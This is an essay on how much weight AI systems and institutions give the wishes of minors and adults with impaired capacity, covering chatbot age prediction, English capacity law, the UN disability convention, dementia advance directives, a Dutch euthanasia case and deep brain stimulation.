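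Anthropic mostly deals with minors by excluding them. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that the terms of service for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, require users to be at least 18 but rely on them to report their own age. Anthropic has said it flags users who identify themselves as minors in a chat and is working on ways to notice subtler signs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it can affect how Claude treats a teenager who gets past the age rule. Other companies can build Claude into products for children, and Anthropic asks them to add safeguards that may include age verification. Officially, then, Anthropic gives no weight to a 15-year-old's wishes on its own website, but another company can decide how much weight to give them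 in its homework app.

### What the law requires

California and New York regulate companion chatbots, programs that hold human-like conversations and can serve as a friend or partner. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that the companion is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law applies the same rules to a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old, with no exemption for minors who understand the risks.

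The word "knows" gives operators a reason not to estimate age, because an operator that never tries will know about fewer minors. New York's law, in force since November 2025, avoids this problem by covering users of all ages. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. A designer can likewise apply a protection to everyone if it inconveniences adults only slightly. This approach doesn't work for things that many adults want and many parents don't want their children to have.

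Court orders and age limits add to the pressure on companies to sort their users by age. TechRepublic reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve AI chatbots. In Australia, where the minimum age for major social media platforms is 16, Meta recently blocked more than 750,000 accounts.

### How often the estimate is wrong

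OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction is "not perfect", but its January announcement gives no error rate. The best-known figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarizes. At times, the system reportedly classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million people with roughly 100 million underage users a week. This figure is second-hand and may be out of date. The rate at which the system classes adults as minors is unknown, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who felt that proving their age would invade their privacy.

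A more recent test suggests that the system can miss users who plainly state their age. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes work by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media. Over a week, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, writing about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies took the stated age into account, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version. The testers were adults posing as 13-year-olds on a few new accounts, so the test can't give an error rate for real teenagers, and a longer history might have changed the result.

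Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of whom are minors, and its classifier correctly identifies 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors.

| | Teen version | Adult version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A third of the people in the teen version are adults (45 out of 135), even though the classifier correctly identifies 95% of adults. This happens because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

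The company could make the classifier more cautious. If the classifier then caught 98% of minors but flagged 20% of adults, it would miss only 2 minors but restrict 180 adults. Protecting 8 more minors would mean restricting 135 more adults, or about 17 for each minor, and statistics alone can't determine whether that is a good trade.

One can write the trade as a rule. Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, M the harm of giving a minor the adult version, and A the harm of giving an adult the teen version. The expected harm of the adult version is pM and that of the teen version is (1 − p)A, so the company should choose the teen version when

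p > A / (A + M)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the threshold is a 1/10 probability that the user is a minor. A tenth of the users in this example are minors, so a new user about whom the company knows nothing is exactly at the threshold. Anyone who thinks missing a minor is more than nine times as bad should therefore start every such user in the teen version. OpenAI's promise about incomplete information sounds like this policy, but Fowler's results suggest that in practice an account registered to an adult stays in the adult version until the system finds fairly strong evidence that the user is a minor.

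There is a good case that mistaking a minor for an adult is worse than the reverse. A child in a crisis may suffer lasting harm, while an adult in the teen version mostly loses access to some content. The adult also has a reason to report the mistake and a way to fix it, whereas a 14-year-old who enjoys the adult version is unlikely to complain. But to fix the mistake, the adult must show a company their face or an identity document, which is a real burden for people who have no document or who use a chatbot because they want to discuss something privately.

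M is also smaller than it first appears, because identifying a user as a minor helps her only to the extent that the teen version is better for her than the one she would otherwise get. Fowler reports that on prompts where clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was necessary, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers before the teen version launched and in 23% afterwards. Testers who discussed self-harm for up to an hour on new linked accounts triggered no alert to a parent, although OpenAI later said that alerts can take several hours to start working on such accounts. Other protections worked, including refusals of sexual roleplay, and the teen version more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. The protections for learning were weaker. A student could get around her parents' Study Hours by deleting a short tag that ChatGPT had added to her message.

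The rule also depends on the assumption that the teen version has no downside for a real minor, and Maya is a counterexample. If 20 of the 90 minors in the table were mature enough to decide about whatever they had asked for, the company would still count all 20 as successes in its accuracy figures. Even a classifier that always judged age correctly would put them in the teen version.

For now, the developer makes most of these decisions. It sets the threshold and chooses what the adult version contains, which determines how serious it is to mistake a minor for an adult. OpenAI planned to let verified adults have erotic conversations, which would have made each such mistake more serious. According to The Decoder, the company's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, after OpenAI had told the board that it intended to go ahead. In March, OpenAI postponed the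 launch indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems.

Baines argues that parents and doctors can both be wrong about a young child's interests, so both should have to give reasons that others can examine. He was writing about children who clearly can't decide for themselves, but the requirement seems at least as fair when the child can argue back. To meet it, a chatbot company would have to publish how often its system fails to identify minors, how often the system restricts adults by mistake, and why the company prefers that balance to another.

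## Adults with impaired decision-making

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, presumes that anyone aged 16 or over can make their own decisions. If a 40-year-old wants to try Maya's crash diet, anyone who wants to stop her has to show that she can't make that decision. If they succeed, someone else decides in her *best interests*. The United Nations committee on disability rights rejects this arrangement. In its view, nobody should lose the power to decide because of a disability, and governments should help people decide instead. An AI system would need a threshold for overruling people if it followed the Act's approach, and would need to be good at interpreting what they want if it followed the committee's.

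### One decision at a time

Under English law, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. They may still have capacity for other decisions. A woman with moderate dementia may have the capacity to refuse a flu vaccination but not to sell her house, and she may make decisions better at home than in an unfamiliar hospital. Assessors must give her all practicable help to decide before concluding that she lacks capacity, and they can't conclude this merely because her choice is unwise.

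The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes a woman with dementia whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She seems confused, but she can repeat what they have told her, including that she may die without the operation. Suppose she refuses the operation. She can clearly retain the information and communicate a choice, and she understands the information if repeating it is enough. But she also talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She apparently doesn't believe that the facts apply to her, so they can't affect her choice, and most assessors would probably say that she can't use or weigh them.

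In 1993, under an earlier test, an English judge reached the opposite result about a man known as C. He was a 68-year-old with paranoid schizophrenia in a secure hospital, and he wrongly believed he had had a great career in medicine. He also had a gangrenous foot, and his surgeon put his chance of dying without an amputation at about 85%. C accepted that he might die but would rather die with two feet than live with one. The judge found C capable of making this decision, and C survived.

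"Use or weigh" is the hardest part of the test to apply, because an assessor has to distinguish a person who can't take account of a fact from one who does but doesn't care about it. Fear makes this especially difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a severely depressed patient who refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of terror, although she agreed to it once before and it helped. Culver and Gert think her refusal should count against her capacity because it is irrational by the standards of most reasonable people. Their critics reply that she is choosing what she now cares about most, and that a test based on what most people would choose leaves too little room for unusual values.

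The Court of Appeal decided an easier case in 1997. A pregnant woman wanted a caesarean but panicked at the anaesthetist's needle, and the judges held that her panic had temporarily removed her capacity. Like Fred, she was making an immediate choice that would defeat her own goal. The depressed patient would rather die than have the treatment, so it is less clear that her fear is keeping her from something she wants more.

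Assessors can disagree badly about whether a person is able to make a decision. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (1997), Marson and colleagues asked five experienced physicians to watch videotaped interviews with 29 people who had mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy older people, and to judge whether each person could consent to treatment. The physicians agreed 98% of the time about the healthy group but only 56% of the time about the patients. For the patients, their kappa was 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When physicians in a follow-up study considered specific legal standards before giving their own opinion, kappa rose to 0.48.

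Cairns and colleagues found much better agreement in *Reliability of Mental Capacity Assessments in Psychiatric In-patients* (2005). Two interviewers saw 55 patients separately, guided by a structured interview, and agreed with a kappa of 0.82. The structure probably helped, but the patients were also different, and more of them may have been clear cases.

When a person fails the test, whoever decides in her best interests must still consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. In 2015, a judge found that Mr B, a 73-year-old with a long-standing mental illness and a severely infected foot, lacked the capacity to refuse an amputation. After visiting him in hospital, the judge ruled that doctors should not operate against his wishes, even though he would probably die soon. Mr B kept his foot, as C did, but C could decide for himself, while the judge decided for Mr B and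 gave his wishes great weight.

An AI system built on the English answer would need to estimate, for each request, the probability p that the person can't make that particular decision, and stop deferring when p exceeds a threshold. English law sets the threshold at 1/2, because anyone who disputes a person's capacity must prove it on the balance of probabilities. A designer who wanted to minimize expected harm would instead set the threshold by comparing the harms of the two possible mistakes, as with age prediction. If deferring to someone who can't decide is nine times as bad as overriding someone who can, perhaps because the refusal could be fatal, the threshold is again 1/10, and the system would overrule someone who was 85% likely to have capacity.

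If the stakes matter in this way, an adult, like a child, could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Some philosophers object that abilities don't change with the stakes. A cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten is equally skilled whether the omelette is for breakfast or for admission to chef school. A lower threshold for dangerous choices may still be justified as a way to protect people, but not as a better measure of their abilities. Training the system on experts' verdicts would not settle where to set the threshold. If the experts disagreed as much as Marson's physicians, it would not give reliable estimates of p either.

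### Helping someone decide

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people *legal capacity* on an equal basis with others, meaning that they can hold rights and make decisions that the law recognizes. Governments must also give them access to any support they need to do so. In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the committee that monitors the Convention accepted that people differ in their mental abilities but interpreted the article to mean that a lack of ability never justifies taking away legal capacity. It objected that governments apply functional tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way and that assessors cannot accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind. Marson's results support the second objection, but those of Cairns and colleagues count against it.

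Support can mean plain language, more time, or a trusted friend who comes along to the bank. If nobody can find out what a person wants after significant efforts, the committee calls for the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of best interests. For the woman with gangrenous feet, a supporter would consider what she has said over the years about hospitals, disability and death. The supporter would also have to judge whether she is refusing an amputation whatever the consequences, or refusing to lose the healthy feet she thinks she has. On the second interpretation, the supporter might conclude that she would want the operation despite her refusal.

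The best-known American example of supported decision-making is the case of Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome. When she was in her late twenties, her mother and stepfather asked a Virginia court to put her under guardianship. Hatch wanted to live with Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert, friends who owned the thrift shop where she had worked. During the case, she had to live in group homes, away from her job and her friends. Her lawyers argued that she could make her own decisions with help. In August 2013, the judge let her live with Morris and Talbert and made them her guardians for one year. During that year, they were to help her make decisions so that she could manage without a guardian afterwards.

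Hatch had a firm, consistent wish that she could put into words, and friends willing to help her carry it out. Her case is strong evidence that courts can take too much power away from people like her, but weaker evidence that nobody ever needs a guardian, since even this judge appointed two.

Harder cases arise when someone's wishes conflict. A man in a manic episode, for example, may want to give away savings he has spent years protecting. The psychiatrist George Szmukler suggests that a person's *will* is their deeply held commitments, while their *preferences* are what they want at the moment. When the two conflict, he would generally follow the will. This resembles Yudkowsky's treatment of Fred's hatred, and it lets a supporter protect the savings without asking what is good for people in general. But someone has to decide whether the man's present wish expresses his will, which seems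 to require much the same judgment as the "use or weigh" test.

Emergencies raise a similar problem. If a woman with diabetes is confused by low blood sugar and refuses the sugar that would revive her, few people would wait for her to agree. A defender of the committee can reply that emergency rules should apply to everyone, disabled or not. That answers the complaint about discrimination, but a rule for everyone too confused to decide is still a functional test.

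Critics also worry that supporters will pass off their own wishes as the person's. The Convention requires safeguards against undue influence, and defenders can fairly point out that guardians have even more power to impose their wishes. The worry is greatest with people who cannot form a view about the decision. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis compare a good trustee to an artificial limb, because the trustee carries out part of the person's thinking without substituting their own ideas. Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, reply that someone who merely inspires a trustee's ideas is not the author of those ideas, just as the tailor makes a suit even if the wearer shows where it is too tight. They accept that many people with milder disabilities can do more than inspire ideas, for example by correcting a trustee's suggestions.

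An AI system built on the committee's answer would have to interpret what the person wants. It would need to explain choices in a way she can follow, learn what she has valued over time, detect when someone else is shaping her answers, and report how certain its interpretation is. It would not be allowed to overrule her for reasoning badly. It could still influence her a great deal, since the same system would describe her options and interpret her replies. Human supporters have this power too, but Hatch had chosen hers, and other people could watch what they did.

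### Contentment as consent

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave legal force to some wishes of people who fail the capacity test. The case concerned Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which entitles anyone deprived of liberty to a lawful procedure and a speedy court review. In the *Cheshire West* case of 2014, the court had held that people who lacked capacity to decide where to live were deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave, whether or not they liked living there. Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* gives the example of an 84-year-old with dementia who lives behind a keypad door but calls her care home "my place" and has never tried to leave. The 2014 test entitled her and many others to independent checks, and applications in England rose from 13,715 to 137,540 in one year.

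Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise the code of practice so that a person who lacks capacity could consent to her living arrangements by expressing her wishes. The Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether this would be lawful, and the court heard the case in October 2025. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) reports that all seven judges held that it would be lawful and overruled *Cheshire West*. Under the ruling, a person who lacks capacity can give *valid consent* to confinement if she is aware enough of her living arrangements to know, and to communicate, whether she is happy with them. If there is serious doubt about how she feels, nobody should infer that she consents.

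The standard for consent can be low. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) describes how the judges reconsidered MEG, a young woman from the 2014 case who lived in a small residential home. She had outbursts, staff sometimes restrained her, and she took tranquillizers. The judges now thought she had consented, because she was happy there and showed no wish to leave. They said compliance should carry less weight when sedatives could be suppressing a person's objections, but they did not think this had happened to MEG.

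Lower courts have been more cautious. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), a law firm's review, covers the first three cases below, Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* covers the fourth, and Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026) covers the fifth.

| Person | Evidence about their wishes | Valid consent? | Deprived of liberty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, in her twenties | Said different things to different people | Not inferred | Yes |
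| Mustafa, 15 | Generally happy at his school, though staff restrained him every 9 or 10 days on average | Yes | No |
| AR, 25 | Wishes and feelings not clear enough | No | No |
| BM, 16 | Trusted his carers and returned willingly, but did not appreciate the restrictions | No | No |
| PK and MK, 18-year-old twins | No apparent objection, but limited understanding | No | No |

The last three judgments did not depend on consent, because the judges decided that the arrangements were too much like ordinary life with support to count as confinement. But the judge in BM's case said that consent is more than contentment or compliance. He wanted the person to have some appreciation of the restrictions themselves, which is more than MEG apparently had to show. If other judges agree with him, the test for valid consent will become more like the test for capacity, although the Supreme Court separated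 the two.

An interpreter may be able to infer little from a person's reactions, as a later judgment shows. AB was a pregnant 17-year-old with a severe learning disability, and everyone involved agreed that a caesarean was in her best interests. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026), the judge did not want to say that AB's wishes were unknown, because AB could express preferences, usually by reacting to what was happening. But the judge would not treat AB's response to a doctor as a preference for the operation, and concluded only that AB had not yet objected and had a very limited understanding of what it would involve. An AI interpreter would likewise have to record the absence of an objection separately from a preference.

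The Supreme Court's ruling seems to move toward Article 12, since it gives weight to the wishes of people who lack capacity. But it also means that a contented person's wishes can remove her right to an independent review under Article 5. That review may matter most to someone who has got used to a bad placement or has never known a better one. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* reports that disability charities reacted with alarm. The judges answered that people in care have other protections, including external reviews and a right to express their views. The strength of this answer depends on whether those reviews happen, and the judge in AR's case stressed that any substitute safeguards must provide meaningful protection.

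The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* explains that valid consent does not apply to care and treatment. The woman with gangrenous feet might therefore consent to living in a care home by being happy there, but her refusal of an amputation would still have to pass the functional test.

The ruling gives less help to people who cannot express any view. The judges approved an earlier decision about a severely disabled 12-year-old who responded like a child a few months old. She could neither leave her placement nor form a wish to leave, so in their view nobody was depriving her of liberty. Kelly and colleagues also note that the judges suggested, though none of the parties had asked for this, that in an appropriate case the view of whoever has authority to decide for such a person could be used to settle whether there is consent.

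### Voting through someone else

Elections raise the question of whether one person's judgment can count as another's. In England, a lack of mental capacity does not by itself bar anyone from voting, but the Mental Capacity Act does not let anyone else vote on a person's behalf. Someone who does not understand what an election is therefore has a vote that nobody can use. Martha Nussbaum argued in 2009 that if a citizen's disability is so severe that she cannot form or communicate a view about whom to vote for, equal respect requires that her guardian vote on her behalf and in her interests. Otherwise, Nussbaum thinks, people like her do not count in politics.

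Wasserman and McMahan reply that no society gives children surrogate votes, although a 12-year-old understands far more about politics than the citizens Nussbaum has in mind. Few people think this insults a child's dignity. Children will be able to vote later, but nobody would tell a 30-year-old that being allowed to vote at 50 is good enough. Wasserman and McMahan conclude that full moral status does not entail a right to vote. A supporter of Nussbaum could instead conclude that children should have surrogate votes too.

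Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a vote is a decision as well as a statement of interests, and a person who lacks self-consciousness and practical reasoning has made no decision for her guardian to carry out. The guardian can protect her interests but cannot exercise her right to vote, just as moving someone's arm in a way she enjoys is not helping her to move it. Other voters are also free to vote foolishly or against their own interests, but a guardian who did this on someone's behalf would be failing in her duty.

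Nussbaum makes a similar concession about juries, where she also wants surrogates. Jurors must set their own interests aside, so the guardian would use her own judgment, and bringing the disabled person into the jury room would serve no purpose. Nussbaum's concern is that the person's name be in the jury pool. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) also want trustees to represent the interests of people who can't do so themselves, but they openly describe this as excluding those people from the right to vote.

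Counting an extrapolated volition is a lot like surrogate voting, because a procedure produces a view that the person does not hold and counts it as hers. Yudkowsky could reply that guardians add their own judgment, while extrapolation develops the person's. This is plausible for someone like Hatch, who already has values and could gain much from more knowledge and time. It is also plausible for someone who formed values before losing her abilities, and Wasserman and McMahan agree that a surrogate could then carry out her will. But if someone has never been able to reason about what to do, the procedure has to add that ability, and there are many ways to add it. As with the super-infant, the result may depend mostly on what the designer adds.

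Suppose ten people split five to five on whether to cut funding for residential care, and an eleventh, who lives in a care home, cannot form a view. Her guardian is one of the five who want the cut. If the guardian votes against it on the resident's behalf, the resident's interests decide the result and the cut fails six to five. If the guardian votes for it again, the cut passes six to five because one person has voted twice. An AI that filled the gaps in the resident's mind with her family's opinions could likewise count those opinions twice and record the second count as her own volition. A designer who followed Brighouse and Fleurbaey would enter her interests separately, under the name of whoever had judged them.

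## Dementia and brain stimulation

A guardian can carry out the wishes of someone who formed firm values before losing her abilities, but those values may conflict with what she wants now. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met while he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember anyone's name. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

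In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had signed an *advance directive*, a set of instructions for a time when she could no longer decide, while she was fully competent. In it, she refused life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. When she signed the directive, she wanted doctors to withhold them, but she now enjoys her life and, as far as anyone can tell, wants to keep living.

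### The case for the earlier wish

Dworkin separates two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are in things people do because they enjoy them. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* gives the example of a casual golfer, whose life is no better than that of someone who finds golf dull. *Critical interests* concern what makes a life go well as a whole, such as being close to one's children or doing worthwhile work. Someone who misses out on these is worse off even if he never notices.

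Dworkin uses this distinction to argue that following the directive is better for Margo. Antibiotics would serve her experiential interests, but following the directive would serve the critical interests she formed over decades, which he thinks outlast her memory of them. For example, a man in a coma still has an interest in his children's welfare even though he can't think about them.

Dworkin also argues that following the directive respects Margo's autonomy. In his view, people's choices matter because they let people shape their lives in line with their own character. Margo can no longer do this because she has lost the sense of having a whole life to shape, so nothing she wants now can replace the decision she made when she still had that sense.

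Dworkin conceded that people might find it unforgivable to let Margo die when she was so plainly happy, but he thought that treating her for this reason would override her autonomy. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* adds that the usual description of Margo leaves out the early stages of her disease, which may have been full of confusion and fear. Anyone who judges her life as a whole has to count those years too.

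The strength of Dworkin's case depends on why Margo signed the directive. If she expected dementia to make her miserable, she was wrong about a fact, as Fred was about the boxes, and following the directive is like giving Fred box A. If she thought contented oblivion was itself degrading, she made no such mistake, and her happiness now is no reason to think she would have changed her mind.

### The case for the woman in the bed

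Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people care as much as he supposes about giving their lives an overall shape, since many take life as it comes. She also points out that people usually write directives with little idea of what dementia will be like. Doctors have to explain an operation before a patient agrees to it, but nobody has to explain anything to a healthy 60-year-old who refuses antibiotics for her future self. The patient as she is now is also the only one who can still enjoy or suffer anything.

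This reply is more convincing against a vague or badly informed directive than against a well-informed one. When the directive is well informed, the reply would let carers ignore commitments that most people think should survive dementia. For example, a lifelong vegetarian might enjoy the sausages at her care home, but her family could reasonably ask the staff to stop serving them to her.

If only present enjoyment matters, it is also hard to explain why anyone should cure Margo. Hershenov raises this objection against Dworkin in *Death, Dignity, and Moral Status*. He argues that Margo's earlier critical interests don't survive the damage to her brain and that her present experiences include no wish for a cure, so neither kind of interest gives a reason to cure her. Dworkin can answer that the earlier interests do survive and favour a cure. That answer works for Margo, but not for someone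 whose brain was damaged before she formed any critical interests.

Hershenov proposes instead that every human being has an interest in healthy development and functioning, whatever they want or once wanted. He imagines a scarce serum that could either heal brain-damaged adults or turn healthy kittens into persons, and thinks it should go to the adults. His view would also settle the case of the super-infant, since growing up is healthy development for a human. But it relies on what is good for humans in general, so it doesn't help a designer who wants to serve a particular person's wishes.

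In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's framework but denies that dementia always destroys the ability to form critical interests. In her view, a patient who can't survey her whole life can still value something, as long as she thinks it is worth caring about and that it would be a mistake to stop caring. A woman with moderate dementia who insists on helping to lay the table because she wants to be useful may be expressing a value, even if she forgets where the forks go. Jaworska thinks carers should then do the planning that the patient can't, a role close to that of the trustee whom Silvers and Francis compare to an artificial limb.

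*Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* describes a similar hypothetical patient, Rupina, who has lost much of her memory and her sense of a whole life but still cares deeply about certain things. If Jaworska is right, carers have a reason to follow such a patient's present values even when they contradict her directive, and that reason doesn't depend on how much she enjoys herself.

The claim is strongest in the early and middle stages of dementia, and it stops applying when the patient can no longer value anything. It is hard to say whether Margo has reached that point. She might believe her daily painting is worthwhile, or she might just enjoy it. Someone could ask her whether she would mind giving it up and why, but she might not be able to answer.

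### Whether the two patients are one person

Dworkin's argument assumes that the woman who signed the directive and the woman in the bed are the same individual. If they aren't, the directive lets one woman refuse antibiotics for another.

*Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter on bioethics, gives the example of a woman called Mary. At 60, she signs a directive refusing antibiotics and artificial feeding if she can no longer do any everyday task, such as dressing or bathing, and no longer recognizes the people she loves. At 75, she meets both conditions, lives in a nursing home, and seems to enjoy being dressed, wheeled about and talked to. Then she gets pneumonia, and the staff disagree about what to do.

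Some philosophers argue that Mary at 60 and Mary at 75 are two individuals, because Mary at 60 was a person, with a sense of herself and her own story, and Mary at 75 is not. The chapter rejects this inference. It would be valid only if Mary could not exist without being a person, but then she was never a newborn baby, since newborns have no life story. The chapter favours two other accounts, on which she continues to exist as long as she has a mind capable of any experience, or as long as she is the same living animal. Since nobody has divided or copied her, both imply that there is one Mary.

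In a more careful version of the argument, there is only one Mary, but her *narrative identity*, her understanding of who she is, has ended, so for practical purposes she might as well be someone else. The chapter's objection is that this considers only the patient who has forgotten and leaves out the younger Mary, who foresaw that she might become this patient and cared what would happen to her. But caring about someone's future does not by itself give anyone the right to refuse her antibiotics. Courts overrule parents who refuse life-saving treatment for their children, however much the parents care. The younger Mary's authority has to come mostly from being the same person as the patient.

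Identity may also be too coarse a concept for a disease that develops over ten years. Jeff McMahan thinks how much reason a person has to care about her own future depends partly on how closely her present mind is connected to her future one. He still thinks doctors should follow the directive, out of respect for the longer and fuller earlier life. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, replies that the directive's authority should weaken as the connection does. That fits the gradual course of dementia, but it makes directives least binding at the stage for which people write them. On McMahan's view, a patient with few connections to her own future also loses less by dying, so her decline weakens the case for giving the antibiotics as well as the case for following the directive.

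### The Dutch euthanasia case

In April 2016, a doctor at a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. Buijsen's *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* gives a full account. The woman's mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia, and the daughter was determined to avoid the same end. Soon after her diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" and when she could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015, she changed this to say that she wanted it when she herself thought the time was right, and at her request.

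She never made the request. At home she often said she wanted to die, always adding "but not now". After she moved to the nursing home, the doctor asked her several times whether she wanted to die, and she answered that things weren't that bad yet. One doctor found her cheerful, though she also suffered, partly because she missed her husband. With the family's agreement, the doctor secretly put a sedative in her coffee. She pulled back when the doctor inserted the drip, and later woke and tried to sit up. Her family helped hold her down while the doctor gave the rest of the lethal dose.

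Dutch law lets a doctor follow a written euthanasia request from a patient who can no longer express her will if the doctor meets the usual conditions for euthanasia, adapted as the situation requires. Five bodies considered whether this doctor had met those conditions.

| Body | View of the written request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia review committee | The two versions conflicted | Doctor had not met the conditions |
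| Regional disciplinary board | Ambiguous, and the doctor should have tried to discuss her plan with the patient | Reprimand |
| Central disciplinary board | Agreed, but thought the doctor less at fault | Warning |
| District Court of The Hague | Clear enough in the light of what the patient intended | No punishment |
| Supreme Court | Doctors may look beyond the wording | Upheld the District Court and set aside the warning |

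The District Court reasoned that if the patient had to choose the moment herself, the document would only be notice of a later request and would be useless once she could no longer make one. It also saw no duty to ask a patient in her condition whether she still wanted to die, because such a duty would defeat the document's purpose.

In April 2020, the Supreme Court agreed that the doctor had acted lawfully. The Dutch Supreme Court's summary of the judgment, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), explains that the procurator general, a senior legal officer, had brought both appeals to clarify the law, so the rulings did not affect the doctor. A written request must specifically ask for euthanasia if advanced dementia leaves the patient unable to express her will, and she must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The summary also says that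 a doctor may have reason to give a sedative in advance if the patient might behave unpredictably.

The Court gave the patient's later words some weight, but less than a competent person's. Once she can no longer form a will about the matter, a doctor need not treat "not now" as cancelling the request. But the same words may still be evidence that the situation she described hasn't arisen, in which case the doctor must not go ahead. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a woman who said things weren't that bad yet. She could have been withdrawing her request, reporting that her life was still bearable, or saying something she didn't understand.

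Buijsen thinks both judgments are wrong. The law refers to a patient who can no longer express her will. Read literally, that describes someone in a deep coma, but this patient could still speak. He also criticizes the Court for never mentioning the rights to life and private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. States that permit euthanasia must protect people who can't make the decision freely and with full understanding.

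The ruling does not support everything Dworkin says about Margo. She is contented, so she would not meet the Dutch requirement of unbearable suffering even if her directive had asked for euthanasia. Her directive only refuses treatment, however, and many legal systems allow that more readily than they allow a doctor to end a life. Dutch doctors also seldom rely on a directive alone. They did so in 14 of the 947 dementia euthanasia cases they reported from 2012 to 2019, or about 1.5%.

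### A mind that doctors can switch

These arguments all rely on one state of mind coming before the other. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease whose states of mind had no such order. He was receiving *deep brain stimulation*, in which a device in the chest sends current through electrodes in the brain.

Three years after surgeons implanted the electrodes, the 62-year-old man became manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabilizer didn't help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric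 ward, manic but able to move and look after himself.

The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because he could then make decisions about his treatment. He chose the stimulation, and they had him committed to a psychiatric hospital.

The earlier Margo is also the competent Margo, so it is easy to confuse the reasons for deferring to each. The man with Parkinson's was competent before the mania and could become competent again after it, usually within hours of a change in the current. A rule that favoured his earlier or later wish would therefore have made the answer depend on the doctors' timetable. The doctors instead relied on the choice he made while competent, which was to live without competence so that he could get out of bed. His choice is a counterexample to the assumption, sometimes used to defend Margo's directive, that any clear-headed person would put staying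 clear-headed first.

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that he may have felt more like himself when stimulated. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* objects that this is speculation, since it isn't based on anything the patient said. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, treat such changes as changes in narrative identity, which divorce or bereavement can also cause. They think the important question is whether patients find the change disruptive or liberating. That is a reasonable question for most patients, but this patient might have answered it differently depending on whether he was being stimulated.

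Such extreme cases seem uncommon. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Lellis, Herbas and Silva, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of stimulation in the same part of the brain. Two of the studies reported mania on its own, while depression was the most frequent psychiatric problem.

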